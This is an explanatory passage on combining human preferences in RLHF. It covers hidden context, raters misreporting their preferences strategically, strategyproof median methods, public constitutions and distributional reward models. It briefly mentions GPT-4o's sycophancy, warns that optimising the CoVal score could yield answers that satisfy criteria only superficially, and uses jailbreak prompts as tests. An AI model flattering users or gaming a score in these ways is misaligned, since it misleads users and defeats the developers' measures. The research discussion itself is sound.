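Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave this information out. This saves most users a little reading, but a poorer student may not find out how to afford college.

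Each comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with hidden context, no method can always recover the average benefit to users from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. To solve this, the developer would have to ask raters a different question, such as how useful each answer was on a scale.

Pooling works well when the hidden differences behave like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The reward model then ranks answers correctly by average benefit. This assumption is plausible when raters are tired or hurried, but not when an answer matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another.

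### When raters have a reason to lie

In the job example, the 60 raters who want A can get it by pretending to prefer C to B, choosing C whenever they see the two together. The other 40 can retaliate by pretending that C is their favourite.

| What raters report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 120 | 140 | 40 | B |
| The 60 report A, C, B | 120 | 80 | 100 | A |
| The 40 also report C, B, A | 120 | 40 | 140 | C |

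In the last row, the chatbot learns to give no advice, although all 100 raters actually prefer B to C. Ordinary raters would rarely know enough about one another's views to plan this, and one person among thousands gains almost nothing by lying. An organised group could do it much more easily.

An aggregation rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by reporting false preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLHF can be strategyproof. They first examined Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that estimates each rater's preferences separately, then uses cautious versions of those estimates to look for the behaviour with the highest total score across raters.

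In the simplest example, one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. The first answer has 0.5 points of each, for a total of 1, while the second has 0.75 points of detail and no warmth, so the method picks the first. If the rater who cares about detail pretends to hate warmth, the first answer's total appears to be only 0.5. The method then picks the second, and the dishonest rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

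#### How much damage one rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. Their proof uses a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose this feature is the number of bullet points, and the method caps the strength of each rater's preference at 100. A hundred honest raters each value a useful answer at 0.9, for a total of 90. A dishonest rater claims to value a useless answer full of bullet points at 100, so that answer wins. They have a reason to lie if the useless answer contains even a little of something they actually want.

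This example works only if the honest raters have very weak preferences. If each of them valued the useful answer at 50 points, one liar couldn't outweigh them. The proof also rules out a general guarantee for Pessimistic Social Welfare, not for the more common practice of pooling everybody's comparisons in one reward model. It doesn't show that one rater could ruin a typical chatbot.

#### Why a strategyproof method can be costly

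A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues found that it must perform badly in some situations. With k raters, it can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable total benefit to all raters, which is 1% for 100 raters.

The proof relies on a result about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. It says that if a rule without an element of chance can elect at least three different candidates, and voters may rank them in any order, the rule can be strategyproof only if one fixed voter always gets their favourite. The argument then goes as follows:

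1. Turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer and each voter a rater. A rater gets a benefit of 1 from their favourite, slightly less than 1 from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest.
2. Run a strategyproof training method on these raters, and call the answer it picks the winner. This gives a strategyproof voting rule.
3. By Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, the rule must obey one rater or have no more than two possible winners.
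4. Suppose it obeys one rater, whose favourite is everybody else's last choice. That answer gives a total benefit of about 1. If the same rater's second choice is everybody else's favourite, it would have given almost k.
5. Suppose instead that the rule can pick only two answers. It gives almost no benefit when everybody's two best choices are different ones.

A later version of the theorem extends the same limit to rules that involve chance. These results describe the worst case, where raters' preferences are unusually hard to combine. If all raters have the same favourite, following one rater's choice leaves no one worse off.

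#### Using the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by making stronger assumptions and using medians. Suppose five raters score how formal a chatbot should be, from −10 to 10, and answer −2, 1, 3, 4 and 6. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 6, the average rises from 2.4 to 3.2, but the median stays at 3. That rater could move the median only by reporting a number below 3, which would lower it, further from the 6 they actually want.

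The method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error, and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case score across the medians those margins allow.

Because the estimates are imperfect, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantees are:

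gain from lying ≤ κ × √(d / n)

lost welfare ≤ √(d / k) + κ* × k × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and k is the number of raters. κ measures how poorly a rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours, and κ* measures this for the best behaviour only. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater would halve the limit on what a rater could gain by lying.

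The second formula is less favorable for large crowds because adding raters shrinks its first term but increases its second. If the crowd doubles, each person must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, and actual losses may be much smaller.

The method also assumes that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making an answer warmer without making it longer or less frank. When this holds and the estimates are perfect, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on whether to increase or decrease each feature, and raters have no reason to lie because each vote has only two options. Real answers involve many tradeoffs between features, which break this assumption. The median also gives no protection against someone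 who controls more than half of the accounts, since they can get the result they want by reporting honestly from each one.

### Asking the public for rules

A developer can ask people how the model should behave and write down the result, instead of collecting votes on thousands of answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method makes this possible by guiding training with a list of written principles, called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

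Researchers have since asked the public for such guidance in several ways. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which members of the public wrote principles for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected the reasons behind those preferences.

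| Project | Participants | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them | The researchers trained a new model on the resulting principles |
| Collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained why | OpenAI revised parts of its Model Spec |
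| CoVal | The same group, and 982 people in a follow-up, of whom 685 were returning | Rated and wrote criteria for good answers | OpenAI published the criteria and used them to score existing models |

#### Collective Constitutional AI

The 2023 project used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, although the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. A program sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The researchers then ranked each statement by the product of the two groups' agreement rates and included those that scored above about 0.72.

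This scoring is a bridging rule. If 99% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agree with a statement, the statement scores 0.59 and fails, even though about 85% of all participants agree. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares only partly meets this objection because it does little for a minority spread across both groups, as is also true of the rule behind Community Notes.

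The organisers also had a lot of influence on the public constitution. They supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, and they removed duplicates, unclear statements and ones that didn't suit the training method, which left 275. They set the passing score so that the constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as the one Anthropic was already using. This made the two resulting models easier to compare, but a different number would have changed which rules the public constitution contained.

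The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories than the model trained on Anthropic's. It performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. These results show that public rules need not make a model less capable, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow specific principles in their constitutions.

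#### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's participants ranked answers to prompts on subjects where people's values differ, without being asked to read the Model Spec. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

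The 80% may overstate public support for the Spec. OpenAI points out that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like.

Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants had also supported political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass targeting. The company postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

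That refusal is defensible, because a person judging a single tailored message may see nothing wrong with it when the danger comes from sending millions. But it also means that OpenAI made the final decision, with the public only advising. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, or report how the changes affected its models' behaviour.

#### Collecting reasons as well as rankings

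CoVal makes it easier to see what people want from an answer. Participants ranked the answers, then rated suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The criteria for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal revealed a conflict that a ranking alone would have hidden. One was to leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it, while another was to include relevant Islamic context.

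In the follow-up study, people judged new answers to 140 of the prompts. A little over 60% of the time, they preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they predict the group's preference better than any one person's.

The scoring formula gives individuals a surprising amount of influence. It multiplies the average rating of a criterion by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2, or 10 points. A criterion seen only by the participant who wrote it also contributes 10 points if that participant rated it 10. This helps unusual concerns survive, but people could easily exploit it if they knew the scores would be used to train a model.

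Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. They warn that training a model to maximise the score could produce long answers that satisfy each criterion only superficially. Training can amplify written criteria just as it can amplify clicks, although with written criteria it is easier to see what is being amplified.

### Keeping different preferences apart

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group, or one model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, instead of combining everyone's preferences into a single score. The developer can then see when an answer divides people, and possibly offer different versions to different users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default can't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users.

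Training a separate model for each group requires enough data from each one. Like the group-by-group method of Ivey and colleagues, it also requires a way to assign each person to a group, which is hard because people belong to many groups at once.

The distributional method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose doesn't need to know the groups. One version learns an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer, and predicts:

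P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If A's average is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, people should prefer A 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, the figure falls to 64%. From the wide spreads, the developer can see that opinions of the answers vary a lot.

The researchers tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models were given no information about which standard applied to each comparison. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The distributional model in this table divides its prediction among a fixed set of possible scores.

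| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Identified the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, avoiding risk | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its average score. It did much better when they penalised answers with a wide range of scores. The improvement therefore came from the penalty, which suited jailbreaks but could also count against an answer that only a minority finds valuable. The tests examined the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

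The main objection to keeping preferences separate is that someone must still choose how to combine them whenever the developer needs a single answer. In the college chatbot example, suppose 80% of users are from richer families and 20% from poorer ones, and the developer knows how useful each group finds three possible answers, from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Richer students | Poorer students | Average over all users | Worse-off group |
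|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of grants | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| One-line mention | 9 | 5 | 8.2 | 5 |
| Full explanation | 6 | 10 | 6.8 | 6 |

A majority vote picks no mention, the highest average picks the one-line mention, and the rule that does most for the worse-off group picks the full explanation. Measuring the preferences better can't settle which rule is fair. Hitzig and colleagues similarly conclude from their own data that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences.

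Favouring the worse-off group gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the benefit to whoever benefits least, is not strategyproof either. A rater who pretends to hate an acceptable compromise can keep the method from choosing it.

A developer can at least make the choice of rule visible by storing an anonymous rater code with each comparison and calculating the result under several rules. The choice matters only if the rules give different results, as they do for the grants. In that case, the developer should publish the results and name the person or body that made the final decision.
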